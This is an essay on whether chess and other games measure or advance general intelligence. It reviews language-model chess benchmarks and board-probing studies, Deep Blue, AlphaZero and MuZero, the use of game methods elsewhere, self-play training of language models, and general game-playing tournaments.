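Some critics see errors of this sort as evidence of a deeper problem than weak play. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post with a summary by Claude, jonathan (2026) argues that the central failure is that the models do not reliably keep track of the board, so they sometimes make moves that competent people would not. A player who moves a rook through a pawn has lost track of the position, whereas a player who leaves the rook undefended may have seen the board correctly but judged it badly.

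There is good evidence that models lose track of the position. *ChessQA* (2025) describes a test in which models must turn a list of moves into the exact resulting position, and reports that they have trouble with long sequences. In the matches that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, the weaker models needed many retries after invalid moves, and typically only 10 to 20 percent of those retries came in the first half of the game. One common mistake was to answer a check with a move that left the king attacked. One would expect such errors from a model that remembers openings and then has to work out the position for itself.

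A count of "illegal moves" can include formatting errors as well as moves that break the rules of chess. In *ChessArena* (2025), OpenAI's o3 made a legal move only 47.3 percent of the time when it had no list of legal moves. Only 1.6 percent of its answers were illegal moves, and the software could not read the format of the other 51.1 percent. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also counts unreadable answers as illegal moves. In that study, 14.4 percent of Claude Opus's answers were unreadable, compared with 0.07 percent for GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort. A badly formatted answer is a real failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about whether the model knows where the pieces are.

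Giving a model a list of legal moves also changes the test. In *ChessArena*, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves 8.7 percent of the time without a list and 0.3 percent with one. For Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model with special chess training, the rate fell from 30.7 to 0.2 percent. Qwen3-8B-Chess won seven games in each condition, all by checkmate with the list and all by forfeit without it. Its training had evidently taught it something about choosing between moves, but not how to tell reliably which moves were legal.

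The list of legal moves does not help every model. Kolasani and colleagues had two models play 30 games each against a random mover and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning equal wins and losses. Removing the option to request legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7 to 36.7 but raised o4-mini's from 73.3 to 86.7. When they gave o4-mini the board in a standard one-line notation called FEN instead of a diagram of chess symbols, its score rose to 95. The rules and the opponent had not changed, so the low scores were partly due to how the model received the position. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, attributes most of the bad play to poor prompting and offers a harness with memory and enforced legal moves. Enforcing legal moves makes the games tidier but removes errors that could show whether the model understood the position.

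### Reading the board out of a network

Researchers can also look for the board inside the network. As a language model reads a game record, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. Let $h$ be this list at some point in a game. A probe is a small separate classifier that tries to tell from $h$ what stands on a given square $s$. There are 13 possibilities, namely six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, and nothing. A linear probe computes

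$$z_s = W_s h + b_s$$

where $z_s$ contains 13 scores, and picks the possibility with the highest score. The researcher uses positions from some games to find good values for $W_s$ and $b_s$, then tests the probe on other games. If it does much better than one could do by guessing from the move number, the activations must contain information about that square, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

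The *'AI chess' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists a study that used this method, Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Karvonen trained a language model solely to predict the next character in records of chess games, and found that its activations represented the state of the board. Because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, Karvonen also edited the activations to change the board they represented, and used the effect on the model's moves to check that the representation mattered.

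That is strong evidence against the claim that predicting text can never produce a model of the board. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which was trained on many kinds of text and may represent chess positions much less well than a network trained only on chess.

Illegal moves and an internal board are also compatible. Suppose that a model represents each square correctly with probability 0.99, and that errors on different squares are independent. The probability that it has the whole board right is

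$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

so it would have at least one square wrong in almost half of all positions. With 0.999 per square, the whole board would be right about 94 percent of the time. (Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more boards entirely correct.) A model of this kind would make illegal moves now and then, and a critic who took each one as proof that it had no board at all would be mistaken. The critic would still be right that it could not be trusted to keep track of a game.

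### Results from 2024 to late 2026

The early scores were poor. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-4o solved half and gave illegal moves in 12.7 percent, while Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2 percent and gave illegal moves in 46.4 percent. Kolasani and colleagues later tested models against a chess engine, and the strongest, o3 at low reasoning effort, had a rating of only 758.

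In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, launched its Game Arena with a chess tournament between language models. The Spectator called the play woeful, though it acknowledged that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. The 2026 report by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues covers a much larger competition, in which 11 models played 40 games per pairing. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no tools or list of legal moves. After an invalid move, the harness reported only that the move was invalid, and a model lost the game if it made four invalid attempts in a row.

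Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, on a scale that puts the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 0. GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The 392-point gap between the top two means that Gemini would be expected to score about 0.91 points per game against GPT-5.2, or about 36 points from 40 games. Gemini needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. The organisers repeated the competition from 20 different openings to check that the ranking did not depend on the opening the models usually played, and the order hardly changed.

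*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, guards against memorisation more strictly. Epoch generated 100 positions from games in which the first six moves on each side were random and an engine of varying strength played the rest. The positions appear in no other source, and each has a single best move. Models receive each position as text and cannot use a chess engine. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 percent. Five human players with ratings from 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and got between 40 and 75 percent right, so a score below 40 percent was weak but not absurd. Epoch says that chess has little broader significance, and uses the puzzles because they are an inexpensive test of planning and spatial reasoning.

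Scores on Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark rose quickly in 2026. In April, Doroshenko, who writes the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken the lead with 1511, compared with 1087 for GPT-5. In May, Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.5 had passed it with 1532.

The newest models appear on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. There the models play against each other and against engines of known strength. They receive the position, the earlier moves and their own previous reasoning, but no list of legal moves. An illegal move gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. These were some of the results in November 2026:

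| Player | Reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | none | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
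| Random mover | none | 400 (fixed) | none | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | none | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 to roughly 2132 on the international federation's scale, which would make it a strong tournament player but not a grandmaster. Many of the ratings are based on very few games. Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort is rated 1198 after a single loss, with an interval from 515 to 1881, which is too wide to show much about how well it plays.

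Small differences in the legal-move rate have a large effect over a whole game. If each move is legal with probability 0.996, a rate the best models of 2026 reach, and moves are independent, the probability of playing 40 moves without an illegal attempt is $0.996^{40}$, or about 85 percent. At GPT-4's rate of 0.869, it is 0.4 percent. *ChessArena* ranked Maia-1100 above every language model in September 2025. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 20 language-model entries rank above it, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

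The scales still disagree badly. GPT-5.5 at medium effort was the best model on Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, with a rating of 1532, but is rated 464 on the Lichess-based leaderboard. One benchmark lets the model request a list of legal moves and the other does not, which must favour some models. But 97.6 percent of GPT-5.5's first attempts were legal even without the list, and if its retries were as reliable, it would forfeit only about 2 percent of 40-move games. Forfeits caused by the missing list are therefore unlikely to explain the thousand-point gap on their own, and neither rating can be taken as the model's strength at chess in general.

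### Weak play that nobody programmed

Going by results, GPT-4 is worse at chess than a program that picks legal moves at random. The random program's rating is 394 points higher, so GPT-4's expected score against it is about 0.09 per game.

GPT-4's play is nevertheless better evidence of a general ability to learn than the random mover's. The random mover is always legal because someone wrote the rules into it, so its legality shows only that its programmer knew them. GPT-4 had to learn the rules from text, through the same training that taught it to summarise an article or correct a program. There are $64 \times 63 = 4{,}032$ ways to name a starting square and a different finishing square, and about 30 of them are legal moves in a typical position. Guessing would therefore produce a legal move less than 1 percent of the time, against GPT-4's 87 percent. Some of that 87 percent comes from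 memory of common openings, but a model with no grasp of how the pieces move could hardly do so well. GPT-4's weak play therefore shows that a general training method can pick up most of a system of rules that its designers did not program.

How informative a model's play is depends on the test conditions. Qwen2.5-Max, which could request legal moves from Kolasani and colleagues' harness, drew 29 of its 30 games against the random mover, mostly by moving pieces about until the games neared the length limit, and lost the other. Since the harness could supply the legal moves and the model added very little, its play is almost as uninformative as that of a hard-coded player.

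A general model's middling chess play can also be evidence of its other abilities. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' chess scores and their scores on a hard programming test. The same comparison can't be made for a hard-coded chess program, because it can't write code. The correlation suggests that some of what improves a model's chess also improves its programming, although the cause could also be that the companies with the most resources train their models more thoroughly on everything.

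It can be difficult to tell from outside how specialised a model is. Queen, the model that Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built at Princeton, writes out its moves and reasons like any other language model, and has a rating of 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which processes the board position. Queen's builders were open about this, and without the network, the remaining language model lost all 32 of its games. If a company added millions of chess games to a general model's training data, there would be no such obvious part to remove, and the model's rating would depend on that preparation more than an observer could tell from its play.

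Even the best of these ratings leaves Heger's claim mostly untested. His learner would know the rules, lose its first games, and play better after a few hundred more. Every leaderboard here averages over a model's games as if its strength were fixed, so a model that improved with practice could get the same rating as one that played at a constant level.

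## The view that building strong game players advances general intelligence

Heger asked only that a general system be able to learn chess. Many AI researchers have made the stronger claim that building strong game players brings general intelligence closer. In the 1950s, they tended to expect such a player to have something like general thought. More recent supporters usually concede that the player is narrow, but point to what the methods used to build it have achieved in other fields.

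### From what chess demands of people to what it demands of machines

Shannon thought a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would "act as a wedge" for attacking problems that did. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines to design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate languages, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions. Like a chess program, these machines would work with things other than numbers, need trial and error and something like judgement, and give answers that ranged from bad to excellent.

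Machines now do most of what was on the list, but chess research helped with some items much more than others. Automatic deduction relies heavily on search, as chess programs do. Machine translation became good through statistics and neural networks trained on translated text, and little of that work came from chess.

In their 1958 paper *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program called NSS, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The reasoning is roughly that people need planning, memory and judgement to play chess well, and they use the same abilities for everything else. A machine that plays well must therefore have those abilities, and could also use them for everything else. The weak step, which Chollet and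 others have criticised, is the assumption that a machine needs those abilities to play well.

That assumption was more reasonable in 1958 than it looks now. Shannon's figure of $10^{120}$ lines of play had ruled out complete search, and computers were too slow for even a fairly deep partial search. It seemed that a strong program would have to consider only a few promising moves, as people do. NSS did this with a set of goals, such as keeping the material balanced and controlling the centre, and generated moves that might serve each one. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. A machine first beat the champion in a match 40 years after that prediction, and it relied on far more search than NSS did.

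### What Deep Blue needed to beat Kasparov

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the chess machine they built at IBM. It lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Shannon had wanted a computer with a "chess organ" in place of the usual arithmetic unit, but thought it would cost too much. Deep Blue had 480 such units, each a chip with an 8-by-8 array of circuits, one for each square of the board, to find legal moves and other circuits to score positions. Thirty general-purpose processors searched the upper part of the game tree and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which searched the last few levels.

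In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined 126 million positions per second on average, or about 23 billion in three minutes. That was enough to search every line to a depth of about 12 plies. With 30 legal moves per position, a tree of that depth has around $10^{18}$ end positions, but ideal pruning roughly halves the exponent and leaves about a billion. Deep Blue therefore had enough capacity left to follow forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further than 12 plies.

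Deep Blue's evaluation function could detect about 8,000 features of a position. Campbell and colleagues created and weighted most of them by hand, which took up the vast majority of their time between the two matches. They added several in response to particular problems in the 1996 games. One rule gave a rook about half credit for a file that a pawn blocked, if the pawn could open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. They report that this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

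Grandmasters also contributed directly. Joel Benjamin and three others prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which Deep Blue checked in overnight runs. None of the openings the team had prepared specially for Kasparov came up in 1997. In positions outside the book, the program gave bonuses to moves that were common or successful in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. Deep Blue also had databases with the correct result of every endgame with five or fewer pieces, though these hardly mattered in the match.

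The inference of the 1950s failed for Deep Blue, the first machine that could have confirmed it. It played chess successfully, but its evaluation of rooks and pawns relied on the knowledge of people who had spent years studying the game, and its chips could only play chess.

### What the critics and defenders said in 1997

IBM said on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called this claim inaccurate and harmful to the field. Many commentators went further than IBM and denied that the machine showed any intelligence, because it searched millions of move sequences "blindly", without understanding the position.

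The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied to them in the New York Times that May. Kambhampati (2009) sent the long version of the article to a university class in *Is DeepBlue intelligent?*. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game afterwards. He thought the complaint about blind search was mistaken, because any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and neurons are presumably as blind as chess chips. He argued that if someone ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its individual computations will look just as mindless.

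McDermott also doubted that people know how grandmasters think. Suppose much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. He is unaware of the comparison, so the right move seems to come from insight. A computer that did the same would have to check the 10,000 positions one at a time where everyone could see it, and people would call that blind too. McDermott concluded that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent and knew a tremendous amount about a very narrow subject.

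This argument is a good answer to the people who dismissed search, but it only modestly supports the idea that chess advances general intelligence. It removes a reason for thinking that Deep Blue's methods could never be part of an intelligent system. One would still need to show that those methods are useful for something besides chess. McDermott himself expected progress to come from many small improvements, with no big breakthroughs soon.

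Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, questioned the goal instead. Nobody criticises a cheese grater for being bad at making omelettes, they wrote, and a chess program is likewise a tool for one job. They still called it intelligent, and compared it to a dog that was the second-best chess player in the world. Everyone would agree that the dog was very smart, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. But such a dog would impress us because it had learned chess with a brain that evolved for other things, so we would expect it to be clever in other ways. Deep Blue was built to play chess, which gives us no reason to expect the same of it. The comparison therefore repeats the failed inference from chess skill to general intelligence.

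The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect that geneticists breed to study heredity. In 1981 the AI researcher Donald Michie still called computer chess the most important scientific study in the world, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that chess could have taught researchers much more than it did. In *AI as Sport*, a book review in Science, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time racing fruit flies. They would have learned a little science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

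McCarthy complained that chess programs lacked particular reasoning mechanisms. Human players discard most moves without examining them, and early programs did too, but around 1969 programmers found that examining every move gave better results. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position, but programmers abandoned this as well. People also divide the board into parts, think about each part separately, and then consider how the parts affect each other. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while the usual programs could no longer search deeply. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers would have to work on such mechanisms.

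The chess programmer Anthony Cozzie, whose reply the Chess Programming Wiki also quotes, disputed the idea that people play with less computation than programs do. If the brain matches positions against several hundred thousand stored ones, he argued, it does far more computing than an ordinary program. He added that competitive programs did not stop anyone from doing other kinds of research. The second point is less convincing, because research needs money. McCarthy recalled that in the 1970s he explained to a US defence research official how a student's chess work would help with recognising complex patterns in general. The official accepted this, but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

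Computer chess researchers disagreed about the value of their work even before Deep Blue. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) describes a conference panel held that year. On the panel, David Wilkins credited chess with several techniques that had spread to other areas of AI, including iterative deepening, in which a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to guide the next. Jonathan Schaeffer agreed that some techniques had spread, but was not sure they justified the effort. He thought most of the work had become engineering, because making a program's move generator 10 percent faster improved its results sooner than years of research on learning would.

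At the same panel, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, proposed an almost "knowledge-free" machine, in which people would name the important features and statistical methods would do most of the weighting. Chess experts had made several rounds of changes to an earlier machine's evaluation function without improving it, and some changes had made it worse. Hsu's idea turned out to be more important for later systems than for Deep Blue, which mostly didn't work this way. But when Campbell and colleagues used an automatic method to check Deep Blue's weights for the pawns that shelter a king, they found the hand-tuned values were systematically too low.

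### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero took Hsu's idea much further, since people did not even name the features. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes AlphaZero's network, tree search and self-play in detail.

The network receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the squares with white pawns, another marks the squares with white knights, and so on, for the current position and several before it. The network outputs a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game, and a probability for each of 4,672 move encodings. The program removes the illegal moves.

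The search then runs a series of simulations. Each starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result so far of simulations that tried the move, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves from that position. $C$ controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages along the path.

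In an invented example, there are two legal moves, A and B, and $C$ is 1. The network gave A a probability of 0.8, and the search has tried it 30 times with an average result of 0.1. The network gave B a probability of 0.2, and six tries have averaged 0.2. A's score is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 6/31$, or about 0.25, and B's is $0.2 + 0.2 \times 6/7$, or about 0.37, so the next simulation tries B. The network's probabilities direct most of the early simulations to A, but B can overtake A if B's results are better.

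During self-play, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and then chose a move with a probability that depended on how often the search had tried it. Once the game was over, training adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result and $\pi(a)$ is the share of simulations that went to each move. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises low probabilities for moves that received many simulations, and the third penalises large weights. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better examples for training the network.

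Silver and colleagues reported that the chess version of AlphaZero trained for nine hours and played 44 million games against itself. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72, for a score of 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected to the conditions, including a fixed minute per move and little working memory for Stockfish. In the version published in Science in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games with more normal time limits, winning 155 and losing 6, which is a lead of about 52 Elo points.

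The designers had still built in a good deal of knowledge about the game. The search used the exact rules to generate moves and to recognise checkmates and draws. The input and output grids suited a game with pieces moving on a board, and the designers scaled the random variation in self-play to the typical number of legal moves. But they gave the system no piece values, opening book, endgame database or human games. The same method, with nearly the same settings, also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat leading programs at both. Each game needed its own training from scratch, and the network trained on chess could not play Go.

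AlphaZero also complicates McCarthy's complaint. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its neural network to avoid searching most moves. This is close to the selective search that McCarthy had found lacking in tournament programs, and a project aimed at winning brought it back. AlphaZero's training used thousands of chips, however, so examining fewer positions did not mean using less computation overall. McCarthy had also written that programs would need to divide up the board to play Go well. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without a component for dividing the board, though its networks may have learned to do something similar.

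Selective search can also miss a winning line. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's approach, on a famous endgame puzzle whose solution is a forced checkmate 15 moves deep. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding it. Of those positions, 92.5 percent were in lines that began with a different first move, and only 7.4 percent were in lines that began with the right one. Stockfish found the solution after about 24 minutes. But when the researchers gave both programs the first move, Leela needed only 5.5 million positions to find the checkmate, while Stockfish needed about 500 million.

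### What MuZero removed

AlphaZero's search requires a program that gives the exact position after each move, and outside games there is often no such program. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, does not need the rules inside its search.

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns what the system observes into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts the final result and which actions are promising, as AlphaZero's network does. The tree search then works with predicted hidden states instead of real positions. Training only requires the hidden state to contain enough information to predict rewards, results and good actions, so it doesn't have to describe the board.

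MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and learned 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's design would have needed a simulator. The game environment still provided the legal moves in the actual position and the winner of each game. But unlike older chess programs, MuZero did not need a perfect simulator.

Plaat describes game programs as having moved gradually from methods that need knowledge of one game toward methods that learn the relevant features themselves. This history is a better argument for the importance of games than any single match, because each game becomes a test of how little a method's designers had to supply.

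### The same methods outside games

A method designed to be general may still be useless outside games, so it matters whether it has since worked elsewhere. In 2018 a group of chemists combined neural networks with the kind of tree search used in AlphaGo to plan how to make molecules, working backwards from the product to available ingredients. DeepMind used MuZero to control video compression on YouTube, where the program sets how much data each frame gets, and reported in 2022 that it reduced the data needed by about 4 percent on average.

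DeepMind's AlphaTensor, also from 2022, turned multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, into a single-player game. The position was a three-dimensional table representing the remaining work. Each move removed a pattern from the table and used one multiplication, and the player tried to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor used a network and search adapted from AlphaZero, and it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. A related system, AlphaDev, treated writing short sorting programs as a game, and some of its results went into a widely used C++ library.

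AlphaProof applied a similar approach to mathematics. Each position was a partly finished proof, and each move was the next step, written in the proof-checking language Lean. A language model proposed the steps, and Lean checked whether they were valid. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed up to three days for some of them.

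DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had tried without success to use tree search in the style of AlphaZero while developing R1, a language model that reasons in writing. A chess position allows about 30 moves, but a text can continue in thousands of ways after every word, and the team could not train a network to judge unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search. R1 still learned through automatically scored practice, as AlphaZero had, but it did so by attempting mathematics and programming problems without tree search.

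In all the successes, as in chess, a computer could score an attempt with little computation and without asking a person. A program can measure a compressed video's file size and picture quality, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof. This suggests that games showed researchers how to make progress on one large class of problems. We can infer less about tasks such as advising a friend or running a school, where good results are hard to define and take years to appear.

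### Language models that train on games

Some recent experiments measure the same model on other tasks before and after it learns to play a game, which tests more directly whether game training improves other abilities. Most of the games have been much simpler than chess.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning and then a move at each turn. The winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side −1. Training made the winning side's text more probable and the losing side's text less probable. This phase of training included no mathematics problems.

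Sides in a game may not have equal chances, so rewarding every win equally would partly reward the luck of moving first. The researchers therefore kept a running average of the reward, $b$, for each side of each game and trained on the difference,

$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is the reward. If the first player's average is 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The second player's average is then −0.2, so a win counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. This correction proved to be essential. Without it, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning before their moves, and their scores on other tests fell from 44 to 40 percent.

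The tests covered eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
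| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large for the base models in the first three rows, which had learned only to predict text. The last two models, which had already had further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. One explanation is that much of the benefit came from getting a base model to use abilities it already had, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Other kinds of training can do this too.

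The choice of training opponent also mattered. Models that practised against random players collapsed, and those that practised against a fixed version of Gemini improved at first and then levelled off. So it was not enough for a base model to practise writing answers and receive rewards. Liu and colleagues think that an opponent that improves along with the model forces it to reason. They also used another language model to look for habits of reasoning in the texts, and found case-by-case reasoning in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the mathematics solutions late in training. This is weaker evidence, since people and models often solve mathematics problems case by case without having played poker.

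In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. In one task, the model was given positions from a game of Snake with two competing snakes on a 10-by-10 grid, and had to name the best and worst next moves. In another, it was given two pictures of an object and had to say whether it had turned 90 or 180 degrees. The model received a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for using the right format.

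After training on both tasks, the model's average rose from 47.7 to 50.6 percent on mathematics problems with pictures, from 44.8 to 57.1 on geometry, and from 54.9 to 81.7 on questions about scenes made of coloured blocks. Controls with Snake alone showed that the correct answers mattered. Normal training raised the average over these three areas from 49.1 to 62.3 percent, while training on randomly chosen answers raised it only to 49.4. Training the model to copy the correct answers, without rewarding its own attempts, made it worse at mathematics and geometry.

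The mathematics result needs some care because the instructions for Snake included mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without this advice, the Snake-trained model scored 48.0 on mathematics, only 0.3 above its starting point, compared with 49.4 with it. The model kept most of its improvement on block scenes, but several models trained on ordinary reasoning problems did about equally well on those scenes, so that improvement did not depend on games.

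Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same base model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points on geometry. Almost all of that lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 percent and the base model scored 45.6 percent. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the format of MM-Eureka's answers than a loss of geometry skill. MM-Eureka scored slightly higher than their model on the other test.

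These experiments support the claim that games can be useful training material much more strongly than the claim that building strong game players advances general intelligence. The trained model scored only 54.3 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash at noughts and crosses, a game anyone can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon. Its ten-point gain on reasoning tests therefore can't have come from great strength at the game.

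### Whether the game result was the evidence

A critic could accept this history and still object that we learned how general the methods were from their later uses, not from the games. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both beat the strongest opponents available, so no one could have told from the match scores that AlphaZero's training method would spread to mathematics and software while Deep Blue's chips would have no further use.

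This seems right about match scores, but people in 2017 could also read that AlphaZero had learned three games with nearly the same settings and no human examples, and compare that with Deep Blue's 8,000 features. They needed both the design, which gave a reason to expect wider use, and the result, which gave a reason to believe that the design worked. Plaat recalls that researchers had long considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students' theses had confirmed it. A general learning method that always loses to hand-tuned programs does not attract people to try it on other problems.

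The successful uses of AlphaZero's methods are famous and most of the failures probably never appeared in print, so hindsight may make the methods look more useful than they are. It is also hard to know what the same researchers would have achieved if they had worked on chemistry or mathematics from the start. Schaeffer raised this kind of doubt when he questioned whether chess justified the effort, and match results cannot resolve it.

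The language model experiments mostly avoid the critic's objection because their evidence does not depend on winning. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the model won 52.3 percent of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself near the start of training and 50.9 percent near the end. Its opponent had improved at the same rate, so only the tests in other subjects could show progress.

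## The view that games are informative when nobody could prepare for them

The builders of the chess systems described so far all knew in advance that the game would be chess. Deep Blue's team could adjust thousands of weights for it, and AlphaZero's designers could choose input grids that suit a board. On a fourth view, this advance notice is why chess results are so hard to interpret, and other games could be informative if played without it. If a system and its designers learn which game it must play only when the test begins, nobody can have tuned the system for that game, so good play has to come from a more general ability to deal with something new.

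### Tournaments without an announced game

David Wilkins proposed such a test at the 1991 panel on computer chess. Levinson and colleagues record his plan for a tournament with an ordinary chess board and pieces, in which programs would receive the rules for moving and capturing, the starting position and the objective only at the start of a match. If the first side to get a knight to the far edge won, a program with Shannon's formula would still guard its queen while the opponent's knight headed for the edge. Wilkins expected brute-force programs to be at a disadvantage because nobody could fine-tune their evaluation functions or their rules for when to stop searching.

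Wilkins credited many of these ideas to Barney Pell, who developed them into a project called Metagame and finished a doctorate on it at Cambridge in 1993. In Metagame, a program generates new games at random from a defined class, and the competitors receive the rules just before they play. Pell chose a class of symmetric games similar to chess and checkers.

A program can learn a lot about such a game by analysing its rules. For example, the number of squares a piece can reach on an empty chessboard, averaged over all 64 starting squares, is 22.75 for the queen, 14 for the rook, 8.75 for the bishop and 5.25 for the knight. If we scale these numbers so that the rook is worth 5, as Shannon had it, the queen is worth 8.1, the bishop 3.1 and the knight 1.9. Shannon's values were 9, 3 and 3. Only the knight is far off, partly because its ability to jump over other pieces makes no difference on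 an empty board. Pell's own player, Metagamer, used several measures like this to evaluate positions in an ordinary search.

The French AI researcher Jacques Pitrat wrote a general game-playing program in the 1960s. In the year after Deep Blue's victory, he called for researchers to move from chess to systems that receive the specification of a new game, study it, and then play reasonably well (Pitrat, 1998). He wrote that as long as a system solves only one problem, critics can say that "most of the intelligence is in the brain of the author".

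In the 2008 thread that Heger started, the subscriber who suspected chess programs of brute-forcing also suggested a better test. The subscriber's post, *If your AGI can't learn to play chess it is no AGI*, describes a system that starts out knowing nothing of chess, Go or sprouts but can learn all three, and calls it a plausible start at a limited AGI. The system might need a lot of practice to play well, but it should also be able to learn games invented after it was written, by people who didn't know about it.

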